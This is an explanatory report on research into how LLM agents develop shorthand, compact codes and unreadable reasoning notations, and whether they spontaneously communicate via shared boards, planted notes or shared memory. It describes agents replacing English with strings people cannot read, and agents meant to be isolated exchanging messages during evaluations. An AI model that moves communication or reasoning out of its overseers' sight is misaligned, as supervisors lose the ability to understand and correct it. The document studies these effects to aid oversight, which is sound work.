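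These labels can help reveal rules of exchange. For example, agents might never edit a shared file until another agent has accepted their proposal. Every message could be in plain English, with the rule visible only in the order of the labels. The researcher would still need to test whether the agents expected this behavior of each other or each had the same cautious habit.

Eichhorn and colleagues divided 1,243 messages into 3,326 units and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to label them with a version of DAMSL. The model had to support each response label with an exact quotation from an earlier message, and software checked that the quotations were genuine. This guards against invented quotations, but a label can still be wrong when its quotation is genuine, and no person labelled a sample for comparison.

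Researchers often report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If raters agree on a share A of the items and would agree on a share C by chance, kappa is (A − C)/(1 − C). Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group discussions about chess puzzles, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the human label for an utterance's communicative function 57.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.514, which implies chance agreement of about 13%. The model matched all three labels on an utterance only 35.5% of the time, and the paper advises against replacing trained human annotators with it.

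Other results are more favourable. *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025) gave two people and GPT-4o the same definitions and examples. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.844, and GPT-4o agreed with one of them at 0.822 and the other at 0.769. Clear definitions probably help, though this test covered only 105 turns from five conversations.

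People also disagree, especially about unfamiliar material. For *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), a collection of students' conversations with ChatGPT, two annotators refined their instructions until they agreed on broad labels at a kappa of 0.910. With two more annotators, average agreement was 0.740. On new messages that nobody had discussed, it fell to 0.578, about the same as agreement between people and a model. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) found fair to substantial agreement among four people who labelled 176 utterances from a cooperative game. They agreed less with automatic labels than with each other.

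The drop on new messages matters most here, because a developing shorthand keeps producing messages the instructions did not cover. People can also agree on a label and be wrong, as when two people take "checked" in its usual sense but the agents use it differently. A model that labels messages from copies of itself may interpret their shorthand more accurately than people do, or it may assign meanings the agents never used. Comparing the labels with what the receiver did next would help settle such cases.

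### Why automatic searches mislead

Large collections of messages are too long for people to read in full, so researchers often have a model flag the messages likely to use an unanticipated convention. The model's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of ordinary messages it does not flag. Suppose 500 messages in a collection of 100,000 use such a convention. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 450 of them along with 4,975 ordinary messages, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would be real cases.

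- It finds 450 of the 500 real cases.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,500 messages, or 4,975.
- It therefore returns 5,425 hits, of which about 8% are real.

The same classifier would do very well on a test set in which half the messages were real cases, with about 95% of its hits correct. The difference comes entirely from how rare real cases are in the large collection. The classifier would need a much lower false alarm rate for most of its hits there to be correct. With 99.9% specificity, it would return about 550 hits, of which 82% would be real.

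Counting every hit as a convention would give a rate of 5.4% when the true rate is 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct this bias using a sample labelled by people. The corrected rate is (hit rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 0.00425 ÷ 0.85 = 0.5%.

When cases are rare, a small error in estimating specificity causes a large error in the corrected rate. If the researchers estimated specificity at 95.5% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be about 1.1%, more than double the true rate. At 94.5%, it would be slightly below zero. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, they would need people to label roughly 7,300 ordinary messages. Even then, they would know only how common the cases were, and someone would still have to read the 5,425 hits to find the real ones.

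A convention is a pattern across messages, so a classifier that reads one message at a time can at best find suspicious wording. Researchers might do better to group messages by sender and topic and look for phrases that become shorter over time. This would still produce false alarms, since any writer may shorten a phrase, but researchers could then test whether just a few dozen candidates are shared.

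### Readable logs and understandable ones

A supervisor with complete logs of agents' messages may still not understand what the agents have agreed to do. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of the AI company Emergence, has remarked that observability is not the same as understandability, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). Emergence runs simulated towns of agents, and Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026) reports that up to half of the messages in some of these towns were indecipherable.

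Such ratings depend on who reads the messages and how much of the history they see. A sentence that looks meaningless by itself may be clear to someone who has read the previous 50 messages. For a legibility score to be useful, researchers would therefore need to report what the readers knew, what task they were given, and how often they agreed. They would also need to include ordinary technical messages for comparison, because an outsider may find human programmers' notes just as hard to follow.

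Other researchers can check these judgements only if they can see the transcripts. Eichhorn and colleagues offer their code and data on request, and the *GlossoGen* team has published its software so that others can run similar experiments. When a company releases only selected excerpts, readers cannot tell whether a striking phrase was typical. Tests that swap partners or delete the history require more than a full transcript, because the researcher has to restart the agents with the same model, notes and instructions. This may become impossible once the developer withdraws the model.

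## Experiments in which agents shorten and rebuild their language

In a laboratory, researchers can delete an agent's history, change its partner or bring in a newcomer, which they can rarely do with agents at ordinary work. They also write the agents' instructions. If those instructions ask for a code, the experiment shows an ability but is weak evidence that agents would invent a code unasked. The main experiments differ a good deal in this respect:

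| Experiment | What the researchers requested or supplied | What arose without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (GlossoGen) | A fast rescue, with a chance to confer between rounds | A compact code that people could not read |
| Carmeli and colleagues, ordinary language | A description of an image, sometimes in one word | Invented words |
| Carmeli and colleagues, invented languages | A concise language, or one that outsiders could not read | Partial understanding between copies that had not shared a dictionary |
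| *From Signals to Structure* | A consistent code, with no ordinary words allowed | Ambiguous signals, and senders that later changed their codes |
| *When LLMs Develop Languages* | A notation that uses little text | The particular symbols and rules |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) | A starting vocabulary of random words | More regular words, some of which came to cover several objects |

GlossoGen and the ordinary-language condition bear most directly on unanticipated conventions. Even in those two, the researchers supplied a reason to be brief.

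### An alien patient and a distant doctor

GlossoGen is an open-source platform for experiments on how agents communicate. Elias Stengel-Eskin, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, led the project with Simon Kirby, a linguist known for his work on iterated learning. The platform records everything that happens in an experiment and lets researchers replay it. According to Schmidt Sciences, the agents by default cannot run code or interact with anything outside the environment, which removes most of the side channels that make working agents hard to follow.

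In the main scenario, SaveVeyru, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which gives off sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill while visiting Earth. A stranger who knows nothing about Veyru anatomy offers to help and phones an expert doctor. The doctor knows how to treat the symptoms but relies on the stranger to report them and the patient's response to each treatment. The patient deteriorates if the two take too long to communicate.

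The task resembles Lewis's signalling game played in both directions. The stranger reports symptoms and receives instructions, and a mistake in either direction can ruin the treatment. If a rescue takes six messages and each has a 95% chance of getting through correctly, all six will get through correctly only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The agents therefore have a reason to shorten their messages, but too much ambiguity would put the rescue at risk.

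The agents start out in plain English. After a round, they enter a "postmortem" stage in which they can review what happened and agree on conventions for the next attempt. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the project, describes an experiment in which an instruction went from a full English sentence to "@D8fB" over several rounds. The string means nothing in English, but the report says the other agent understood it and acted on it.

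If the original sentence had 150 characters, the new instruction would be 97% shorter, but it would probably save less computation than that. Models process text in tokens, which average about four characters in ordinary English, so the original would be roughly 38 tokens. An arbitrary string breaks into smaller pieces, and "@D8fB" might need four tokens. The instruction would then be about nine times shorter in tokens, compared with thirty times in characters, and operators who pay by the token would still save money.

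The researchers report that such codes appeared with "no overt instructions to produce coded forms of communication" and no need to hide anything from onlookers. The alien story does not seem to be essential, since Schmidt Sciences also shows agents developing a language under pressure in the game "Spot the Differences". But the platform's designers were looking for language change and chose conditions that might produce it, so the codes hardly surprised the people running the experiment. They might well surprise a company that gave its agents similar conditions for commercial reasons.

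### What made the agents abandon English

According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the change requires pressure towards efficiency, a strong underlying model and access to the postmortem. The argument about penalizing length predicts only the first of these. The experiment with images by Carmeli and colleagues helps show the effect a length limit can have on two agents with no shared history.

In the ordinary-language condition, a model described one of ten images so that a receiver could pick it out. Nobody asked the model to invent words, and GPT-4o coined almost none when it was limited to two words. But when it was limited to one, it coined a word for 46% of the flags, 14% of the photographs and 64% of the computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Some of these words were easy to interpret, such as "Laptopcat" for a photograph. Others, such as "Zylo" for one of the scenes, gave the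 receiver very little information about the image.

Coining words under a tight limit did not clearly improve accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL coined no words under the same limit, but accuracy on the scenes was 51%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Mistral's Pixtral coined a word for 75% of the flags, but accuracy was 9%, about what a receiver would get by guessing.

Each round used a new set of images and the models had no earlier exchanges to build on, so these coined words were not conventions. The experiment captures only the first appearance of an odd word. An agent at work faces a similar limit when it has to fill in a short status label or name a file. If other agents then reuse the word, it can become a convention, but this experiment cannot show how often that happens.

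The second condition, a strong model, is harder to interpret because the meaning of "strong" changes from month to month. According to the news report on GlossoGen, it meant the most capable models available at the time. If that is right, more models should be able to invent such codes as newer ones come into use. But ability alone is not enough, since pairs of GPT-5 in the experiment by Jones and colleagues built conventions for ambiguous figures but hardly shortened their descriptions.

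The postmortem makes the process quite different from the gradual drift that Lewis described. His two acquaintances stopped making appointments because each came to expect the other at the usual place. Agents in a postmortem can use English to propose a code, discuss its failures and adopt a correction, which avoids most of the trial and error. The discussion may also give a supervisor something close to a glossary, if someone keeps a record of it as well as the coded messages.

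Many teams of agents at work have an equivalent of the postmortem stage, such as when one agent writes a review of a finished task for the others. An operator who wanted to discourage private codes might therefore start by looking at these reviews. Removing them would be less certain to work, because an experiment can show that no code develops without a postmortem only for the number of rounds it runs, and agents at work may exchange thousands of messages.

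The conditions probably apply more to compact codes than to conventions in general. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes simulated worlds in which agents' own expressions spread through their groups, although nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. A coined term can catch on because it is apt or because others have used it. Replacing a sentence with five characters takes more coordination, and agents have little reason to try unless length puts them at a disadvantage.

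### Where agents keep a code

An agreement reached in one round helps only if the agents remember it in the next. *From Signals to Structure* tests how the form of an agent's memory affects this. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini played a signalling game for 200 rounds. The game had eight objects, one for each combination of color (red or blue), shape (circle or square), and size (small or large). In each round, both agents saw four of the objects, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender wrote a fixed number of letters, the receiver chose an object, and both then learned the answer. A receiver guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

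The researchers varied the number of available letters and the message length. They call the number of possible messages the channel's capacity. Two-letter messages made from five available letters give a capacity of 5² = 25, and three-letter messages made from three available letters give 3³ = 27.

All the agents could see the last 20 rounds. Some also had a longer-lasting memory, in one of four forms. These were the results in the last 50 rounds with a capacity of 27, averaged over three runs:

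| Memory in addition to the last 20 rounds | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A shared table of signals that had worked, kept by the researchers' program | 82.7% |
| None | 66.0% |
| A private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 65.3% |
| A private list of ten entries, with one edit allowed per round | 52.7% |
| The same list plus one general note | 46.0% |

More memory did not always help. Outdated entries piled up in the lists and contradicted newer ones. The general note was supposed to hold insights about the code as a whole, but by round 30 it had usually become a reminder of the instructions, such as reusing whatever had worked.

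The shared table did best, but the paper treats it as a case of agents reading meanings off a board instead of forming a convention. This seems too strict, because the program filled the table only with signals that had already succeeded, and a different set would have worked equally well. The table stored a convention much as a shared glossary does, and agents at work often have files that could do the same.

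The private notebook was more useful at other capacities. With 25 possible messages, agents with a notebook were right 86.7% of the time, and agents without one 74.7%. With 64 messages, the figures were 76.0% and 58.0%, though three runs of each were too few to establish how far accuracy falls at this capacity. The notebook's poor result at a capacity of 27 shows that accuracy depends on more than the number of messages. Three-letter messages generally did worse than two-letter messages at similar capacities, perhaps because the agents had more positions to coordinate.

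Showing agents more past rounds did not make up for the lack of a notebook. In single runs with 64 possible messages, agents without a notebook got 52% right whether they saw the last 20 rounds or the last 40. Agents with a notebook got 94% right when they saw only the last 10. The paper's explanation is that an agent without notes has to work out the code again each round from the examples still visible, while an agent with a notebook can write down what it has worked out.

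Using eight messages for eight objects proved fragile, contrary to a common theoretical expectation that a code works best when there are exactly as many messages as objects. Agents with a notebook and agents without one both averaged 54.2% accuracy over eight runs each. Nearly all the runs either reached at least 66% or stayed at 56% or below.

A simple calculation helps explain this. If a sender chose one of eight messages at random for each of eight objects, the chance that every object would get a different message is 8!/8⁸, or 0.24%. With 25 messages, the chance rises to (25 × 24 × … × 18)/25⁸, or 28.6%. Models don't choose at random, but early clashes, where two objects get the same message, are much more likely when there are no spare messages. They are also harder to repair. A sender with 25 messages can move one of the clashing objects to an unused message, but a sender with eight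 first has to find the only one left unused, and the receiver has to follow. Most pairs that had trouble early did not recover.

Accuracy could fall even after agents had developed a successful code. With a capacity of 27, agents with a notebook were right 76.7% of the time in rounds 101 to 150 but 65.3% of the time in the last 50. The senders' notebooks suggest that accuracy fell because some senders reassigned an existing signal to a different object, which made the receiver's experience with that signal misleading. *From Signals to Structure* calls this convention drift and proposes telling senders to treat established signals as fixed, but it does not test this.

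The set-up closely resembles real work in one way: many agents have limited room for past messages and keep private notes that other agents never see, and two agents' notes can become inconsistent. But agents at work can ask for clarification in English, which the game forbade, and they seldom learn after every message exactly what the sender meant. The study used one small model and ran most settings only once, and the paper describes its results as indicative. They show more about how memory can preserve or damage a code than about whether agents would start one.

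### Codes with parts and codes without

Most of the agents in the memory experiment treated each message as an indivisible label. In the clearest exception, the sender used its notebook to assign "A" to red, "C" to blue, "D" to circle and "E" to square, and it combined a colour letter with a shape letter. The receiver never adopted this system. It kept a list of whole messages and was still right 88% of the time. A sender and receiver can therefore share a working code even if they interpret its structure differently.

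Agents can also do fairly well with an ambiguous code. Among agents with no extra memory at a capacity of 27, 75% of the objects shared their usual signal with another object. The receiver could often tell which one the sender meant because only four objects were in view. If every signal covers two objects, the other object that shares the target's signal has a 3/7 probability of being among the other three candidates. The receiver is always right when that object is absent and right half the time when it is present, which gives 4/7 + 3/14 = 11/14, or 79%. For the same reason, an agent at work may be understood when it uses an ambiguous abbreviation, until it meets a case in which both readings are possible.

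Ambiguity of this kind had already appeared in the 2024 simulations by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, where passing a language of nonsense words to new agents sometimes left a vocabulary with too few distinct words. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) later tested people as well as models and found that pairs of a person and a model produced more human-like vocabularies.

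The 2024 models started with nonsense words, so the simulations could not show whether agents would depart from English. GlossoGen's agents instead start with a complete language and build something else out of it.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the resulting languages are compositional and "morphologically productive", meaning that users can build new words from familiar pieces, as English speakers do with "un-" and "-able". A researcher could not establish this from a single string. If an agent used "@D8fB" to request one treatment, the researcher would want to check whether a related treatment had a related string, and whether the other agent could interpret a combination it had never received. A code that passed both checks would be much more flexible than a list, because the agents could use it for patients they had not yet met.

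The agents' shortened codes could be new languages, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe them, or encoded English. Compositional structure is not enough to show that a code is a new language, because a regular set of abbreviations inherits structure from the phrases it shortens. For example, agents that write "RB" for the Rotterdam branch and "AB" for the Amsterdam branch have a code with reusable parts, but the parts are those of the English phrases. Better evidence of a new language would be a code that drew distinctions that are awkward to express in English, or that combined its parts by rules not taken from English.

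*From Signals to Structure* gives another reason for caution about the word "new". It gave the agents the features of colour, shape and size in plain words, so they only had to attach signals to categories they already understood. The same is true to some extent of any language model, which has learned from human writing what a symptom or a treatment is.

If the code is encoded English, a supervisor should be able to turn each message back into a sentence with a good glossary. If it has acquired its own grammar or categories, a glossary might leave out part of the meaning, and the supervisor would need to study how the agents use the code.

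### Newcomers, weaker models and people

The new agents learned GlossoGen's codes from use, without attending the postmortem at which others had agreed on them, and they took an active role in learning. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that weaker models could learn a code that they could not have invented, so the strong model is needed at the start but apparently not afterwards.

This matters for teams that mix expensive and cheap models, as many do to save money. A strong model might develop a shorthand with a partner, and cheaper models that joined later could pick it up. Replacing the strong model would then do little to remove the shorthand, because the remaining agents' recent messages and notes would still contain it. An operator would also have to clear or translate those records.

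The researchers conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what it has learned from the last. They are right to claim only the potential, because although the spread of a code to agents that could not have invented it is a substantial part of this process, a full demonstration would also need later generations to keep improving the code until it surpassed what any of them could have produced from English alone.

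People did worse than newcomers with the GlossoGen languages. Carmeli and colleagues compared people and models in more detail, using their own invented languages. They asked 15 people to act as the receiver and choose from ten made-up flags using GPT-4o's description. Neither the people nor the models received a dictionary.

| Receiver | Ordinary language, up to five words | Concise language, one word | Opaque language, up to five words |
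|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |

The paper concludes that models can develop languages that they understand better than humans do. This is clearly correct for GPT-4o reading descriptions written by GPT-4o, but the average model did about as well as people, so the advantage seems to belong more to copies of the sender than to models in general. Invented words don't explain the whole drop from 85% to 43%, because the concise descriptions were also shorter, with one word instead of up to five. The 43% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. Many of the words were blends that a person can partly decode, such as "Snowswoop", from one of the photograph sets.

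Having the sender's dictionary made an opaque language much easier for another model to understand. When GPT-4o used such a language for flags, a Qwen2-VL receiver chose correctly 43% of the time with a dictionary it had made up itself and 94% of the time with GPT-4o's. The researchers did not give people the dictionary, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty came from missing definitions rather than from the limits of readers' ability.

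The sender invented the concise language because the researchers told it to, and they gave its dictionary to the receiver. Pairs then reached 89% accuracy on flags with descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% for ordinary language of similar length. The dictionaries had about ten entries for ten images, so in many cases the sender had just given each image its own name. For the scenes of simple shapes, GPT-4o occasionally defined new words using earlier ones. For example, it defined "zorp" as a matte cylinder and "plok" as a small cube, and then "snarp" as a zorp and a plok close together.

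The accuracy figures don't account for the extra text needed to send the dictionary. An agent at work would have to define its terms before using them, and if the images changed every round, ten definitions might be longer than all the ordinary descriptions they replaced. The design therefore shows what models can do with a ready-made short language. Whether such a language would shorten communication overall depends on how often the same things recur.

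### Notations for a model's own reasoning

Agents also write text meant only for themselves or their copies. Before answering a hard question, a model usually writes out intermediate steps, which can run to thousands of tokens. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes an automatic search for shorter ways to write these steps. The researchers show a model between 200 and 2,000 solved problems and ask it to invent a symbolic notation that uses as few tokens as possible but still lets it reason. The search produces several hundred notations, each described on a "card" that lists its symbols, grammar and rules of use.

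The search then works somewhat like breeding. The model solves new problems with each notation, and the program keeps the solutions that are correct and short. It shows the model these solutions and the notations used to write them, and the model revises the notations. The best notations pass unchanged into the next generation. After five generations, the model can choose a notation for each new question, or combine several for a hard one. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

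The paper reports that this cuts the text a model generates by a factor of three to six while maintaining accuracy. In one of its best results, the model Qwen3-32B solved 89.4% of 500 competition-level mathematics problems with an average of 206 tokens, compared with 89.3% and 845 tokens for ordinary written reasoning. The reported range somewhat overstates the reduction in the main comparison, which covers four models and seven sets of problems. Across those 28 cases, the reduction runs from about 1.6 to 5 times, and it is threefold or more in 12.

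The models shortened their solutions least on the hardest problems. On the AIME, a demanding American mathematics contest, they cut their token use by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7, and three of the four lost 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, so some of the words in a long solution evidently help the models reach correct answers.

The token counts also omit the cards, which are 500 to 2,000 tokens long and which the model has to read before it can use a notation. On the 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 639 fewer tokens, which is less than the length of many cards. The method may still be worthwhile, because a model reads faster than it writes and a server can process a card once and reuse the result. It is most useful to an operator with many similar questions, because the search takes several days on eight graphics processors.

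The models produced all of this on request. The researchers say they did not discover a language independent of human ones, since the models had already learned mathematical symbols, abbreviations and ordinary prose. The "agents" in the study are separate runs of a model that propose and revise notations. They do not use tools or work together over a long period.

The study shows that models can drop most of the readable text from their reasoning with little loss of accuracy on many tasks. A company that automatically tuned its agents' instructions to lower its bill could be selecting for similarly unreadable reasoning, especially if readability did not count towards the score. The experiment cannot show whether such tuning would produce a private notation without the initial request to invent one.

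The paper acknowledges that compact notations could make human auditing harder, and suggests that a smaller model could write a readable explanation to go with the final answer. That would help a user who wants to know roughly how the system reached its result, but an auditor looking for a mistake would still need the card to check the explanation against the notation.

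## Experiments in which agents choose whether to communicate

The agents in GlossoGen and the signalling games had to exchange messages to do their tasks. Agents at work can often choose whether to communicate, and they can't build a convention together unless one of them writes something and another reads it. Eichhorn and colleagues wanted to know which models communicate when nobody tells them to, and whether communicating helps. One reason they give for their study is that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated began exchanging messages during evaluations.

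### Hidden functions and a message board

Each run had five agents, all copies of one model, and each agent had eight hidden functions to predict. A function took six numbers and returned one, but only three of the six affected the result. For each function, an agent could choose inputs and see the outputs a limited number of times (the query budget). It then wrote code to predict the outputs for 4,096 new inputs.

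The score for a function was 1/(1 + E), where E is the average squared error. Perfect predictions would score 1, and the researchers scaled the functions so that always predicting zero would give an error of about 1 and a score of about 0.5.

Task overlap is the number of functions that all five agents had in common, from zero to eight. The agents did not know which functions they shared. With full overlap and a budget of eight, an agent working alone had eight observations of each function, while five agents that chose different inputs and pooled their results would have 40.

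Each agent had instructions to maximise its own average score. In one condition, the instructions also included the sentence "A shared message board is available through read_board and post_message." They contained no mention of other agents and no request to cooperate, although the word "shared" is a fairly strong hint. In the isolation condition, the agents had neither the sentence nor the board.

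### Which models posted and which gained

These are the averages over ten runs per model, with full overlap and a budget of eight:

| Model | Score in isolation | Messages per run | Change in score with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
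| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.01 |

Argon gained by far the most, from 0.629 to 0.943. For a single function, those scores would mean that the squared error fell from 0.59 to 0.06. Sol and Astra also improved clearly. The other changes are about as large as those of the four models that never posted, so they are weak evidence that the board helped.

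Models that did better alone tended to post more, but ability at the task explains only part of the difference. Argon, Fable and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored nearly the same alone, yet Argon posted about six times as many messages as either of the others. Opus never posted, while Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored only slightly higher alone, posted seven or eight messages per run.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found no link between general capability and cooperation among eight models from 2025. Ten copies of a model each needed information that other copies held. The copies lost nothing by sharing, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and always answered, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached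 95%. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. o3 evidently did poorly mainly because it did not pass on what it knew.

These models are old, and newer ones may share information more readily, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in more recent models. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts favoring the right one were split among the agents. The majority chose correctly about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5 and 17–36% of the time with the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Here the more capable models did better. Whether an agent shares what it knows probably depends on its training and the situation as well as its ability.

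### Scarcity and relevance

Eichhorn and colleagues based their predictions on research into social learning, or how people and other animals learn from each other. Individuals tend to rely more on others when learning alone takes a lot of effort and when what others know is relevant to their own problem. The researchers therefore predicted that agents would communicate more when their query budgets were small, provided their peers had useful information, and when they discovered that they shared tasks. They tested this with five models, using budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 queries and agents that shared zero, four or eight functions.

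The prediction about shared tasks was fairly accurate. Luna never posted, but each of the other four models posted more on average when tasks overlapped. The overall effect was statistically clear only for Astra. For Sol, it depended on the budget.

With a budget of 16, Sol agents posted 3.4 messages per run with no overlap and 3.6 with full overlap before anyone had read a peer's message. After that, they posted 7.7 and 31.8 respectively. The agents seem to have tried communicating regardless of overlap and continued only if the replies were useful. In one run without overlap, an agent told a peer that their values did not match and never posted again.

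The prediction about scarcity was less accurate. Terra and Fable posted more when budgets were smaller, but Sol and Astra posted most at budgets of 8 and 16 queries. A smaller budget gives an agent more reason to ask for help, but it also leaves its peers with less information to share. Even so, five agents with four queries each could have pooled 20 observations of a shared function. In the conversations the researchers inspected at this budget, Sol and Astra often asked only for general advice, not for specific data. At 32 queries, the gains largely disappeared, and one Sol agent noted that its own queries were "probably enough".

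According to social-learning theory, a group can also copy too much, because if everyone copies, nobody makes discoveries worth copying. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested this with ten agents that repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at what a peer had just picked and earned. A simple algorithm earned more when it could watch its peers. Three language models earned 30–52% less per token than they did without peers, though the drop was statistically clear for only one of them, GPT-OSS-20B. The options that GPT-OSS-20B agents copied were usually better than any they had found themselves, but the group tried far fewer options.

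In a second experiment, agents could copy and revise each other's skill files, which are written procedures that an agent reads before a task. By the end, most agents' files descended from one or two of the group's first revisions. Jha and colleagues measured performance, not language, but one agent's abbreviations could plausibly spread through a group in the same way.

### Reports, pooled data and "HOLD"

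The models that posted used the board in different ways. More than 90% of what Fable and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote was assertions, and neither model asked for information. In most Fable runs, agents found the board empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. Sol and Astra agents usually followed their own plans first, then pooled their observations.

Argon agents organised the work earlier than Astra agents did. In one Argon run, an agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" while it found out which inputs mattered. The others waited, then tested complementary inputs. One agent worked out which inputs interacted, two more built models of those interactions, and a fourth combined their work in its own solution. In an Astra run with the same functions, the agents first shared results after using seven of their eight queries, so they had few left to coordinate.

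Early planning is especially useful for copies of one model, because they may otherwise choose similar inputs. If all five agents tested the same eight points, pooling would give them eight distinct observations instead of 40. Some repetition can help, though, by making it easy for agents to discover that they share a function. The example code in the instructions queried the point where all six inputs are zero, so agents that ran it on the same function would get the same output. One agent told a peer that they had "identical tasks/origins".

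The "HOLD" request resembles the telephone rule in Oberlin because it settles who acts and who waits. The agents could also have chosen a different member to go first. But a single request that others accept is an agreement for that occasion only. It would become a convention if agents later waited without a request because they expected someone else to start. Each run began with fresh agents, so such a convention could only have developed within a run.

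Some of the messages contain a more familiar kind of shorthand, which nobody asked the agents to invent. One agent offered to "run p4 and p5", meaning two proposed query points, and another replied, "Do NOT run p4 or p5". A reader would need the earlier messages to know which points these were, but could easily look them up there.

Other researchers set such rules in advance. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), the prompt explains how identical agents should use a shared log, and agents claim separate approaches by racing to create numbered folders. The Argon agents had no such instructions and worked out their own division of labour.

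### A planted note

In the experiment with the unannounced shared folder, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board. The instructions still did not mention other agents, but the folder contained a note from a fictitious "Agent 006", who asked the others to post their task IDs and observations so they could look for matching functions.

Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with a budget of four or eight queries, and they wrote more when their tasks overlapped. Terra wrote less, and Fable rarely wrote anything. All four models wrote less when the budget was 32. Luna never replied, though 149 of its 150 agents found the note. Some Fable agents reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their assignment or might be untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

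The contrast between the note and the empty folder suggests that these agents needed some sign that another party might be there. The announcement on the board could have served the same purpose. Finding the note took little initiative, because the instructions told every agent to explore the whole workspace and read any text files. The note also told agents what to share and why, so any common format in their replies might have come from it.

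The researchers acknowledge several limits. They used one family of tasks, the eight functions were fairly similar, and every group was five copies of one model with equal budgets. Agents gave up nothing by posting, and none had a reason to mislead the others. The researchers also supplied either the board or the note, so the results cannot show how readily agents would make contact without that help.

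### Private notes that other agents read

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave agents no sign that anyone else was present. Four copies of a model each received an arithmetic problem and a store where they could save values under names they chose. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it.

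Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, the second had to add up those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could see the other's number, so each had to find its partner's sum in the store to reach the answer, 34 × 39 = 1,326.

In all 50 runs, GPT-6 Astra's agents read a value that another agent had written. Claude Sonnet 5's agents did so in 2 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's never did. The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. In 493 of the 501 runs in which an agent listed the store's contents and saw another agent's entry, an agent then read such an entry. When the researchers put the partner's value in the store beforehand, all four models they tested found and used it almost every time.

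One ordinary sentence in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting", also made a large difference. Without it, the number of runs in which an Astra agent read another's value fell from 50 to 1. All the agents looked at the store when they started, while it was still empty, but the sentence made them look again after their partner had written something. An operator could easily add such a sentence to improve accuracy without realising it would also open a channel between agents.

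To test whether the agents were writing for each other, Abrahamsson and colleagues secretly gave each agent its own store. The number of runs in which both Astra agents got the answer fell from 49 of 50 to zero, but they saved their results just as often, which suggests that they were keeping notes for themselves. Consistent with this, only 21 of the 381 agents that read another's value mentioned another worker or agent in their reasoning. The agents coordinated, but they do not seem to have relied on any expectation about each other, so this was not a convention.

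The agents also did not have to develop a shared vocabulary. In 396 of the 615 reads, the agent used a name that appeared in the task, such as "C_A". Agents also chose matching names by accident. In the run described above, the other two agents had unrelated problems about number sequences, and both saved their answers as "eighth_term". The second answer replaced the first, so the agent that had saved first then read 77, remarked that it was wrong, and submitted its own answer, 52. A simple count would include this as an exchange of information. In a different set of runs, GPT-5 nano appeared to coordinate 17 times, but only two cases remained when the researchers excluded names that the reading agent had already used.

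A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original system, and found much the same pattern, but the figures were less stable. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 26 of 49 runs in the original and 7 of 28 in the rebuilt version. GPT-5.4 could not be compared because the software rejected its replies in 49 of 50 runs. When the second researcher also reworded the task, Astra's result fell to 41 of 50, although its reasoning setting was different too. The basic effect seems real, but the rates depend heavily on wording and software.

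### Numbers that follow a pattern

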